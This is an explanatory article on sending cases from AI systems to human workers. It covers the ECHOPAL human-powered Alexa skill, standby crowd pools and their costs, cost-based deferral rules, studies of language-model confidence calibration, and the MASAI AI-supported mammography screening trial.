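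None of these studies covers a live assistant. Chorus asked workers to write quick replies on unfamiliar subjects, and using a chatbot seems more tempting for that than for answering questions about one's own opinions. Chorus also awarded points for replies that other workers found convincing, which language models are good at producing.

Whether it matters that a worker uses a model depends on why the system includes a person. A worker who gets a list of gift ideas from a model and removes the silly ones may help a user more than a worker alone. But if the system passes a question to a worker because its own model failed, and the worker asks a similar model, the user may pay and wait for the same wrong answer.

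Voting also becomes less useful, because it works best when workers make different mistakes. Suppose three workers each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If they decide independently, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If all three copy one model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the vote is always unanimous. A system like Evorus would then learn from votes that mostly reflected another model's answers.

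Xu and Malkin found signs of this uniformity. They asked participants who they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using a model, 16 chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist. Participants were also asked how drone operators should handle their data. The answers suspected of coming from a model covered more points than the others but were more alike.

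Designers have no simple way to prevent this. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no use, but they had flagged only four people without the request, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting but still suspected at least 27.5 per cent of participants of using AI. They also found that 29.4 per cent gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

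The threat of losing payment is not much of a deterrent either. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, and the workers were paid for all of them. They recommend tracking workers across many studies, since leaving out the top 5 per cent would have cut the rate of assistance from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A service like Chorus would have to vet workers this way before a conversation begins, because it has only a minute or so to find them and even less time to investigate a reply.

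## ECHOPAL: a person behind a smart speaker

Someone who types a question to Chorus can do something else until the answer arrives, but someone who speaks to a smart speaker usually stands there listening for a reply. Huang and colleagues, whose paper lists the three arguments for human-powered components, built ECHOPAL in 2019 to measure how much of a problem the wait would be.

ECHOPAL ran on an Amazon Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa. It was a skill, a program that outside developers can add to Alexa, and a person wrote its replies.

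### From speech to typing and back

The user said "Alexa, open ECHOPAL" and started talking. Amazon's software turned the speech into text and sent it to ECHOPAL's server. A worker in another room heard a "ding", read the message and had 25 seconds to answer. The Echo read the answer aloud and listened for the user's next sentence.

The worker's page had a typing box with a countdown, links to Google's search, map, weather and news pages, and four ready-made replies such as "Could you repeat that again?" It also offered suggestions from Cleverbot, the chatbot that Evorus had used. When 10 seconds remained, the page played a "dong" to call back any worker who was still searching.

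When the time ran out, ECHOPAL sent whatever was in the typing box, or a random suggestion if the box was empty. One user heard the speaker say it hoped to help them "grow and become st", and asked who ST was.

### Working around the platform

Alexa's designers had assumed that a program would write the replies, and the most serious consequence was the time limit for replying. The exact limit in 2019 is unclear. Huang and colleagues give it as 10 seconds, but also report that Alexa waited more than 30 seconds for a reply during their tests. The 25-second countdown could only have worked with the longer limit. Six weeks after the study, Tzeveleka (2019), writing for Amazon in *Tips for Developing High Performance Alexa Skills*, told developers that Alexa waited at most 8 seconds. Huang and colleagues found about the same limit in July 2021 and knew of no way to extend it. A programming guide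 carried by O'Reilly gives 5 seconds for Google's assistant.

Amazon's *Progressive Response REST API Reference* explains how a skill can have Alexa say something like "Please wait while I look that up for you" while it prepares the full answer. This makes the wait less puzzling, but the skill must still answer within 8 seconds.

Alexa also had no supported way to accept free-form speech. A developer had to list in advance the kinds of request a skill would handle, with example sentences and blanks, called slots, for details such as a city or a date. Amazon had offered a slot that accepted anything, but withdrew it after October 2018. Huang and colleagues borrowed a workaround from other developers, a slot called catchAll that contained 156 unrelated words, including scientific terms, place names and first names. They suspected that it worked because the words covered a wide range of sounds.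 They then added common English words, bringing the list to just under 350. This seemed to improve recognition, though they did not measure by how much.

To protect users' privacy, Amazon gave skills only the text of what users said. When a user asked about "any winter sports", the text read "anyone a sports", and the worker could not play the recording to check. VizWiz had avoided this problem by letting workers play the user's question.

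ECHOPAL therefore offered three alternative versions of each message. One method converted the text into a sequence of speech sounds and looked for the closest match among about 8,000 sentences from recorded telephone calls. It tended to change the meaning, turning a question about a favourite scene in a film into "What's your favorite news?" The final version used a neural network that Huang and colleagues trained to turn sequences of sounds back into sentences. They randomly dropped or swapped some of the sounds in the training examples so that the network would learn to handle similar mistakes. The network stayed closer to the original text but turned the winter sports into "dunce caps". Workers rated the accuracy of these alternatives 2.6 out of 5.

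The workers often did better by guessing what users meant. One worker received the question "how do I sign recursion to a 5 year-old", where "sign" was presumably a mishearing of "explain". The worker replied with the riddle about Pete and Repeat in a boat, which is a fairly good explanation of recursion for a five-year-old because its answer makes the teller start again.

ECHOPAL did not prevent the Echo from cutting users off. If a user paused too long mid-sentence, the Echo stopped recording and sent the unfinished sentence. After each reply, it listened for about 10 seconds, and if the user said nothing, it either transcribed background noise or closed the skill. Almost all users complained about this. Those used to Alexa had less trouble because they had learned to speak only while the light on top was on.

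### Eight pairs of students

The study took place over five days in September 2019, with nine users and eight workers, all of them students. Two of the users shared a session. Users first spent five minutes talking to each of two socialbots, chatbots that university teams had built for a competition run by Amazon. They then talked to ECHOPAL for 20 minutes about anything they liked, knowing that a person would answer.

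The workers sent 350 replies, which took 17.68 seconds each on average. The 27 ready-made replies averaged 10.04 seconds. The 12 Cleverbot suggestions averaged 22.5 seconds, probably because ECHOPAL sent some of them itself when the worker ran out of time. The other 311 replies were typed and must have averaged about 18 seconds. If every session lasted the full 20 minutes, users spent almost two thirds of the time waiting.

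Workers used buttons for 33 of 82 replies (40 per cent) in a pilot study, but for only 11 per cent in the main study. The final version locked Cleverbot's suggestions for the first five seconds and asked workers to type if they could, which may explain part of the drop. Huang and colleagues gave up some speed to get replies that a person had written.

ECHOPAL's average response time was 6 to 23 times as long as the 0.77 to 3.09 seconds that commercial voice assistants had taken in a test on mobile phones. The actual difference for users was larger, because the ECHOPAL measurement ran only from when the server received the text to when it received the worker's reply, leaving out the earlier speech recognition. The workers were also already at their desks, whereas Chorus had to find its workers first.

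On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated the replies an average of 4.0 for accuracy and 2.56 for speed. Five of the nine users thought ECHOPAL was better than the socialbots, three saw no real difference and one thought it was worse.

That is a slim majority in a very small group, and three of the nine users knew their worker. One pair were roommates who talked about a dog, a duck dish and the worker's graduation photographs. Neither a socialbot nor a stranger could have had that conversation. Huang and colleagues noticed that friends had more fluent and enjoyable conversations, but they did not report the friends' ratings separately. If all three users who knew their worker preferred ECHOPAL, only two of the other six did.

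Users also always tried the socialbots first, so practice with the Echo may have helped ECHOPAL. The accuracy rating was only the users' impression. One worker told a user that the solar system has nine planets "Cause I believe Pluto counts", and answered a question about a football score with a joke. The two users who shared a session disagreed about whether ECHOPAL was consistent.

The response times are more reliable evidence because they come from 350 measured replies. With an 8-second limit, Alexa would have timed out before most of the workers' answers arrived, and even button presses would have been two seconds too late on average.

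The workers already felt rushed by the 25-second deadline. Some typed "I don't know" because they had no time to look something up, and one said that only short answers were possible. They rated the search links as the most useful feature and wanted ECHOPAL to run searches for them automatically. Users liked ECHOPAL for its answers, not its speed, so a shorter deadline would have removed much of the reason to include a person.

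### Paying people to wait

A public version of ECHOPAL would also have needed to find a worker whenever a user started talking. VizWiz had kept workers busy with old questions until a new one arrived. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) tried a cheaper standby pool. They paid Mechanical Turk workers half a cent to one cent a minute to keep a browser tab open, and let them do other work. When a task was ready, a message popped up and a chime sounded.

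To find out how long workers would stay alert, the researchers had 280 people wait for a simple task, which was to click on all the verbs in a paragraph. The maximum waiting time ranged from 30 seconds to half an hour.

| Maximum time on standby | Median time to respond | Workers who did the task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.77 seconds | 86.6% |
| 1 minute | 1.77 seconds | 87.2% |
| 2 minutes | 1.91 seconds | 82.9% |
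| 5 minutes | 2.18 seconds | 75.1% |
| 10 minutes | 3.34 seconds | 66.4% |
| 30 minutes | 10.32 seconds | 49.4% |

A small bonus prevented most of the decline. When workers on a ten-minute standby could earn an extra three cents by responding within two seconds, 61 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of those without the bonus. Letting workers play Tetris while they waited helped only slightly.

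These times measure how quickly a worker came back, before doing any work. The median worker needed another 3.35 seconds to click on a first verb. Bernstein and colleagues got complete results quickly by choosing tasks that took only a few clicks. Their camera application, Adrenaline, recorded a ten-second video and had several workers move a slider to the best moment. As soon as a third of them had stayed in the same part of the video for two seconds, Adrenaline cut the rest, and it repeated this until one frame was left. The median time to a finished photograph was 11.6 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds when the researchers took the first worker's choice.

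ECHOPAL's workers had to write each reply, which can't be done by moving a slider. A standby pool could have provided a worker in about two seconds, but that worker would still have needed around 18 seconds to type each answer. Bernstein and colleagues had also considered strict time limits for workers but rejected them because, in their experience, the stress led to poor results.

### How many people have to wait

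Each request takes a worker out of the pool, and the service has to recruit a replacement. If several requests arrive close together, the pool may be empty when the next one comes. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger and Miller, 2012) uses Erlang's loss formula to calculate how often this happens. The same formula gives the chance that a caller finds every telephone line busy.

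The formula needs two numbers. One is the size of the pool, *c*. The other is the traffic intensity, *ρ*, which is the average number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement. The share of requests that find the pool empty is

(*ρ*^*c* / *c*!) / (1 + *ρ* + *ρ*²/2! + … + *ρ*^*c* / *c*!).

Suppose a service gets one request every two minutes on average and needs one minute to replace a worker, so *ρ* is 0.5. With one person waiting, the share is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 per cent, because the place is empty for an average of one minute after each worker leaves and then filled for an average of two minutes until the next request. With two people, the share is 0.125 / 1.625, or about 8 per cent. With three, it is 0.0208 / 1.6458, or about 1 per cent.

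The service pays for waiting only while a place is filled, and on average *c* − *ρ*(1 − share unserved) people are waiting. The table gives the hourly cost at half a cent a minute, the rate Bernstein and colleagues used, and at $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage at the time.

| Pool size | Requests not served at once | People waiting on average | Cost per hour at $0.30 each | Cost per hour at $7.25 each |
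|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.67 | $0.20 | $4.83 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1.54 | $0.46 | $11.15 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.51 | $0.75 | $18.17 |

At 30 requests an hour, a pool of three people adds 2.5 cents to the cost of each request at the lower rate and 61 cents at the minimum wage. Neither figure includes the cost of the work itself.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest choosing the pool size by putting a price on each request that has to wait. If that price is $1 and workers are paid 30 cents an hour to wait, a pool of four is cheapest, although a pool of three costs almost the same. At the minimum wage, a pool of two is cheapest, and about one user in thirteen has to wait. The nearly instant service in the experiments therefore depended on paying workers very little to wait.

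The formula also assumes that every worker responds, but 10 to 20 per cent of workers in the earlier experiments never did. If 15 per cent fail to respond, a pool of three misses about 16 per cent of requests instead of 1 per cent, and enlarging the pool hardly helps. The service has to call a second worker as soon as the first seems to be missing. That works well for a photograph, but it uses up several of the 8 seconds Alexa allows.

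Bernstein and colleagues write that the formula depends only on average rates. This is true for the time it takes to replace a worker, but the formula also assumes that requests arrive independently of one another. If many people ask for help at once, for example during a power cut, more of them will find the pool empty than the formula predicts.

Sharing a pool of workers saves a lot of money. Ten separate services like the one above would need 30 places in total to keep unserved requests at about 1 per cent. If they shared one pool, *ρ* would be 5, and 11 places would be enough because the services are rarely all busy at once. About six workers would be waiting for a request at any time, instead of 25. But every worker would need to be able to handle requests for all ten services.

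A service can also call workers before it needs them. In a test with 50 workers, Bernstein and colleagues called people back early and had them watch a "Loading..." screen for up to 20 seconds. When the task appeared, they started moving the mouse after a median of 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.36 seconds for workers called at the moment the task arrived. ECHOPAL could similarly have called a worker when the user said "open ECHOPAL", before the first question.

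In 2012 one customer could keep 20 or 30 Mechanical Turk workers on standby without difficulty. With that marketplace closed, a new service would have to build its own pool of workers, and a small service would have no other customers to share the pool with.

### Three ways out

Huang and colleagues suggest three ways to make putting a person behind a smart speaker more practical. One is to let the worker hear the user and speak the reply. Their example is Pechat, a Japanese gadget that attaches to a stuffed toy and lets a parent use a phone to talk to a child through the toy.

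Speaking instead of typing would help a good deal. A ten-word reply takes 10 seconds to type at 60 words a minute but 4 seconds to say at 150, and the user hears the beginning at once. The worker would also no longer need the unreliable transcripts. But Amazon would have to give outside developers recordings from people's homes, and looking up a restaurant would take as long as before. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be close to an ordinary call centre.

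Another suggestion is to limit the service to one kind of task, such as the work of a receptionist. Trained staff would know most of the answers, and software could predict more of the replies and offer them as buttons. But requests predictable enough for a button are the easiest to automate completely. Automating them would leave the staff with the unusual requests, which take the longest.

The last suggestion is to let ECHOPAL answer later instead of immediately. The user would ask the speaker something, people and software would work on it, and ECHOPAL would reply by voice, email or chat. Huang and colleagues mention TalkBack, a device for public spaces that combined human and machine answers. People gave better answers than the automated version in a range of cases, but took almost 10 minutes when there was no earlier conversation to draw on. That delay is acceptable for someone who wants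 ideas for a birthday present, but not for a driver who is lost.

Of the three, only a delayed reply removes the time limit altogether, but it also means losing the live conversation that ECHOPAL was meant to provide.

### Alexa with a language model

Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around language models. Yoshitake (2025) announced the new version, Alexa+, in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, along with tools for connecting outside services to it. Alexa+ can now handle most of what ECHOPAL's users asked without a person's help.

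Alexa+ was not always quick. The Decoder reported that internal documents from before the launch listed delays of up to 10 seconds on older Echo devices, against a target of 2 to 4 seconds for basic requests. Futurum Group's *Amazon's Alexa+ Challenges GPT and Gemini with Voice-First Design* mentions users who waited 10 to 15 seconds to hear the weather, presumably on old hardware. In these reported bad cases, Alexa+ took about as long as an ECHOPAL worker took on average to press a button, which was 10 seconds.

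Outside services now have less time to answer than ECHOPAL did. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), developers can connect their services to Alexa+ through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software. The feature is still in preview. Amazon requires the developer's server to answer in less than 500 milliseconds, and ECHOPAL's workers took about 35 times as long.

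Amazon's other rules are a little more lenient. Its *Functional Requirements* recommends returning search results within 3 seconds and calls for a message such as "Searching flights — one moment…" when a partner takes longer. It is unclear how strictly Amazon will apply the half-second rule, but a person could not type a useful answer even in 3 seconds.

A worker would also lose control of the wording. ECHOPAL's speaker read the worker's sentences aloud as written, but Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide* explains that the outside service returns data and Alexa determines what is said. If a worker wrote that a medicine label was hard to read and the dose might be wrong, Alexa could leave out the doubt.

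These rules limit how long a server can take to respond, but a person could still work between turns. The server could immediately reply that someone was looking into the question, then give the answer when the user asked again. This would resemble the delayed conversation that Huang and colleagues proposed. But the design guide says services should finish the task within the conversation, and Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* says a service with serious dead ends will fail certification. Amazon describes these criteria as preliminary, so it is unclear whether it would accept "I'll get back to you" as an answer.

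## Revolt and the rules for sending a case to a person

ECHOPAL sent a worker everything its users said, even questions that Alexa could have answered. Under the long tail argument, a person would handle only the rare requests, which would cost less. But the only paper Huang and colleagues cite for this argument is about labelling data.

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) aims to spare developers from writing detailed labelling instructions. If a developer asks crowd workers to mark every picture of a cat, the workers may disagree about a cartoon cat, or a cat beside a dog, because the instructions don't mention such cases. A developer who mistakes this disagreement for carelessness may refuse to pay for honest work.

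Revolt has several workers label each picture and makes use of their disagreements. If they all agree, the label stands. If they disagree, they explain their choices, read one another's explanations and sort the disputed pictures into categories such as "cartoon cats". The developer then decides whether a cartoon cat counts as a cat, and can later reverse that decision for the whole category without paying for new labels.

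In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without instructions but cost more than ordinary crowd labelling. Developers can recover some of the extra cost by reusing the categories. The version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they did not.

These experiments do not test the long tail argument, because Revolt's workers help a developer prepare training data and are not a human-powered component of the running system. Kamar (2016) had already drawn this distinction in *Hybrid Intelligence and the Future of Work*.

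Revolt also doesn't show that software can pick out difficult items. People look at every picture, and their disagreement marks some pictures as ambiguous. Those pictures can be common, since a collection may be full of cartoon cats. Sending one to a worker during live use wouldn't help, because whether it counts as a cat depends on what the developer wants, and different workers would give different answers. For cases like these, the developer should make one decision for the whole category.

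### When a person is worth asking

To decide whether to send a case to a person, a designer has to compare two costs. Let *m* be the chance that the software is wrong, *h* the chance that the person would be wrong, *r* the cost of asking the person and *L* the cost of an error. If the software answers, the average cost is *m* × *L*. If the person answers, it is *r* + *h* × *L*. Asking the person is therefore cheaper when

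*m* > *h* + *r* / *L*.

Under the rule, a rare case, like any other, is worth sending to a person only if the software is sufficiently more likely than the person to get it wrong.

An early version of this rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a program should refuse to classify an item. Refusing more items leaves fewer errors among the rest, but somebody has to deal with the refused ones. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains the cost-based version, in which the program should refuse when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of refusing. If an error costs $5 and a refusal costs $0.50, the program should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent confident.

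Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for refusing a case, whoever takes it over. Allowing for that person's mistakes makes deferral less attractive. If the person is wrong 4 per cent of the time, the confidence at which the program should answer drops to 86 per cent.

Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the program's estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate cutoff for each class of item. Separate cutoffs also make sense when one kind of mistake is worse than another. For example, a program should need more confidence to report "no tumour" than to report a possible one.

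### An example with 10,000 requests

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests. Its software gets 2 per cent of the 9,000 common requests wrong and 30 per cent of the 1,000 rare ones. People get 4 per cent of either kind wrong. An error costs $5 and a review costs $0.50, so the service should ask a person whenever the software's chance of error is above 0.04 + 0.50 / 5, or 14 per cent. It should therefore send only the rare requests to a person.

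| Requests sent to people | Reviews | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 480 | $2,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | $7,000 |
| All 1,000 rare ones | 1,000 | 220 | $1,600 |
| 500 rare and 500 common ones | 1,000 | 360 | $2,300 |

Sending all the rare requests and no others to a person saves $800, a third of the cost of using software alone. But the software has to recognise which requests are rare. Each rare request sent to a person saves 80 cents on average, while each common one wastes 60 cents. If the software's confidence score flags only half of the rare requests and also flags 500 common ones, the saving falls to $100.

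These totals exclude the fixed costs of building the handover and keeping people available. If those costs come to $200, the service with the imperfect score costs $2,500, which is $100 more than using no people. To break even, the service would have to send 625 of the rare requests to a person while still sending only 500 common ones.

The saving also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Even without the fixed cost, it disappears if they get 6 per cent of the 1,000 requests wrong instead of 4. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a similar break-even point from an environmental case study. It predicted that sending reviewers the selected cases would be worthwhile only if they were right at least about 93 per cent of the time, and the measured threshold was between 90 and 95 per cent.

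### Rare requests and hard requests

Even if the system sends every rare request to a person and no common ones, most reviews in the example are unnecessary, because the software would have answered 700 of the 1,000 rare requests correctly. No one reviews the 180 errors it makes on common requests.

A score that identified the 480 wrong answers themselves would do far better. If people still erred on 4 per cent of them, the total would be $336, about a fifth of the $1,600 for sending every rare request. They might err more often, because what confuses the software may confuse them too. But even if they got half of these cases wrong, the total would be lower, at $1,440.

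Some cases worth sending to a person look ordinary. An ECHOPAL worker described receiving the message "okay if X plus 7 equals 15". Sums like this are common, but this one was difficult because it left out the question. The worker pointed out that a person would guess the question and answer 8. A system that sent people only unusual topics would not have sent them this message.

### Learning a person's weaknesses

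The rule compares the software with a person on each case, but a confidence score describes only the software. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a program to take account of the person's accuracy as well as its own, which they called learning to defer. In their example, a program that detects melanoma is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If it were trained to use only its own confidence, it would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its low confidence.

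Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. The program had to predict whether a defendant would offend again, or how serious a patient's other illnesses were. A second program, which had some extra information, stood in for the human decision-maker. In one experiment, they made the second program less reliable for defendants of below average age and for male patients by reversing its answers about them 30 per cent of the time.

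The program that had learned to defer sent more cases from the group where the decision-maker was reliable, and fewer from the other. Although the decision-maker was less accurate than the program overall, the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. A program that deferred based only on its own uncertainty did worse at every rate of deferral. These results show that the method can find a weakness the researchers planted, but a real person's weaknesses may be harder to find and may change.

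Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly trained the program to answer and to defer by adding "ask the person" to its list of possible answers. Joint training matters most when the program is small or has little training data, because the program can leave to the person what the person does well and specialize in the rest, instead of being trained separately to do well on everything.

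In one experiment, the program sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and horses. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person by drawing from 50 labels that crowd workers had given each picture. This simulated person was right 95.2 per cent of the time overall, but only 91 per cent on cats.

| Method | Pictures sent to the person | Accuracy of program and person together |
|---|---|---|
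| Person alone | 100% | 95.2% |
| Comparing separate confidence scores | 20.5% | 95.1% |
| Training to answer and defer together | 48.3% | 96.3% |

Joint training gave the most accurate result, but it needed more than twice as many reviews as using confidence scores. For every 1,000 pictures, it took 278 more reviews to avoid 12 more errors. At 50 cents a review, each additional error avoided would cost about $11.60, more than twice what an error costs in the example above. The program was trained only for accuracy, and Mozannar and Sontag note that their method can include a charge for asking the person. With such a charge, the program would have learned to ask less often.

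They also found that adding a fair reviewer can make a system less fair. A program that looked for offensive tweets wrongly flagged harmless ones at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 3 points. When confidence scores decided whether the program or the reviewer handled each tweet, the whole system's gap rose to 44.9 points. Designers therefore have to test the combined system, since good results for each part don't guarantee a good result for the whole.

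Learning to defer also needs a record of how the person decided similar cases. A hospital might have one for its doctors. VizWiz and Chorus recruited whoever was available, so they could at best have learned the habits of an average worker. Madras and colleagues thought this might be enough, because people tend to share some weaknesses.

### How well language models rate their own answers

Language models can state a confidence score for almost any answer if asked. A designer can apply the cost rule directly to these scores if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a confidence of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. The designer can instead send the lowest-scoring answers to a person, which only requires wrong answers to score lower than right ones.

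A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 80 per cent. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong. Conversely, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested several open models whose scores separated right answers from wrong ones well but were poorly calibrated.

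Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They tended to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

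In one of the tests, the models received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which that person would die, and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from American life tables. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2 per cent, while the true figure was 9.6 per cent. This pattern is bad for deferral because the system keeps hard cases that it should send to a person and sends easy ones that it could have kept. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this test, and their average stated confidence across all its questions was within a percentage point of the true figure.

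Newer models' test results differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers nobody could know. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but several models did worse than this baseline despite reasonable accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

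*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined how much confidence models from six companies expressed in their wrong answers. Of the 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence score, 120 scored above 80 and only 15 scored below 50. A system that sent an answer to a person only when it scored 80 or below would have missed 72 per cent of these errors.

In the same study, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98 per cent, but its answers were right about 82 per cent of the time. With the costs in the example above, an 18 per cent chance of error justifies asking a person, but a system that relied on the stated 98 per cent would not ask. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the easier of the study's two conditions, and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

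Small models that run on a phone or laptop could gain the most from handing over difficult questions, but the one that *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited gave no usable signal of when to do so. On factual questions, its confidence averaged 98.8 per cent and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.471). About 68 per cent of its answers were wrong and stated with high confidence. No confidence cutoff can pick out the wrong answers, because their scores look the same as those of the right ones.

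Research mathematics is a much harder test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chances for each. After removing problems that were unclear or already solved, they had 87 left. The model's estimates averaged 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only 9.

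Still, the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75 per cent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Somebody with a limited budget would do well to try the highest-rated conjectures first, without treating the percentages as accurate. The model had left out problems that it predicted it would probably fail on, so the study doesn't show how well it identifies them. A low score also wouldn't be a reason to send a conjecture to a mathematician, since no person had settled these conjectures either.

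### Language models that hand over cases

Handing a case to a person requires both a confidence score and a way to decide when that score is too low. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), eight language models made that decision themselves. They first predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest had cancelled or a lender had approved a loan. Each model then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

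The prompt usually contained a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. It was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100 per cent, so the model would hand over most cases even if the hint implied that its prediction was certain to be right. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore find that its staff suddenly had far too much work, or almost none.

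Without the hints, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages could hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 78 per cent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some online comments.

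Instructions helped when the model also did extra reasoning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that an error was four times as bad as asking a person, so they should hand over any case where their chance of being right was below 75 per cent. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7 per cent of the time with neither the instructions nor extra reasoning, and 87.1 per cent with both. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved from 62 to 78.8 per cent.

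They then trained the Qwen model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on. But the hint supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to read a number and multiply. When they removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy and got about 84 per cent of its choices right. Training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate the accuracy, which is harder.

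Another approach is to have a second program estimate whether the first is right. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks the rules. The second program used the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, the confidence it stated, and two special answers it could give, one for missing evidence and one for rules that did not cover the case. This gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than existing methods. Having the model reason step by step made the scores worse in this setting, because the model became too confident.

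The two special answers also separate cases that need different treatment. A blurred video can go to a senior reviewer. If the rules don't cover a post, the company has to change the rules, much as Revolt's developer had to decide about cartoon cats. Sending each such post to a reviewer would leave the next one just as unclear.

The costs in this study make it hard to justify sending posts to a person. A review cost about 64 per cent as much as an error, so even with perfect reviewers, a post was worth sending only if the model was more than 64 per cent likely to be wrong. On one of the datasets, the model was wrong only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. But the formula that Bachar and colleagues used to choose the cutoff counts each caught error twice, by setting its cost to zero and also subtracting that cost as a saving. This lowers the break-even point to 32 per cent, so the formula favours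 sending more posts to people than the stated costs justify.

A system can also try a stronger model before sending a case to a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that passed questions from a small model to a large one, and then to human experts. The system did better than a single model on two sets of science questions and one set of medical exam questions, but not on MedQA, another medical set. As models improve, more of the questions that reach the experts will be ones that a strong model could not answer, and the experts may find those difficult too.

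The calculations by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju and by Bachar and colleagues assume that a person correctly settles any case they receive. In practice, the person may be wrong, a possibility that the MASAI trial of cancer screening could test with real patients. The person may also be busy, as can happen when many driverless taxis need help at once.

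## The MASAI trial: software directs radiologists' attention

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and find cancer in about 5 women in 1,000. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need both readers.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every one and a half to two years. In the region around Malmö, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see what the first decided. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

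Second readings find few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.44 per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Two readers still miss some cancers. When researchers looked back at the previous mammograms of women diagnosed between screenings, they found highly suspicious signs in 20 to 30 per cent.

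### One reader or two

After a radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned the examination to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also see the program's marks on suspicious spots, but only after a first look without them. The program separately flagged the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

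The software never decided a case on its own, unlike a system that defers only its hard cases to people. It determined whether one radiologist or two would read an examination. Nobody had to be on standby, because a mammogram can stay in a list until a radiologist is free. The hospital did have to set up separate lists in its image archive, and 306 examinations that the software failed to score received ordinary double reading.

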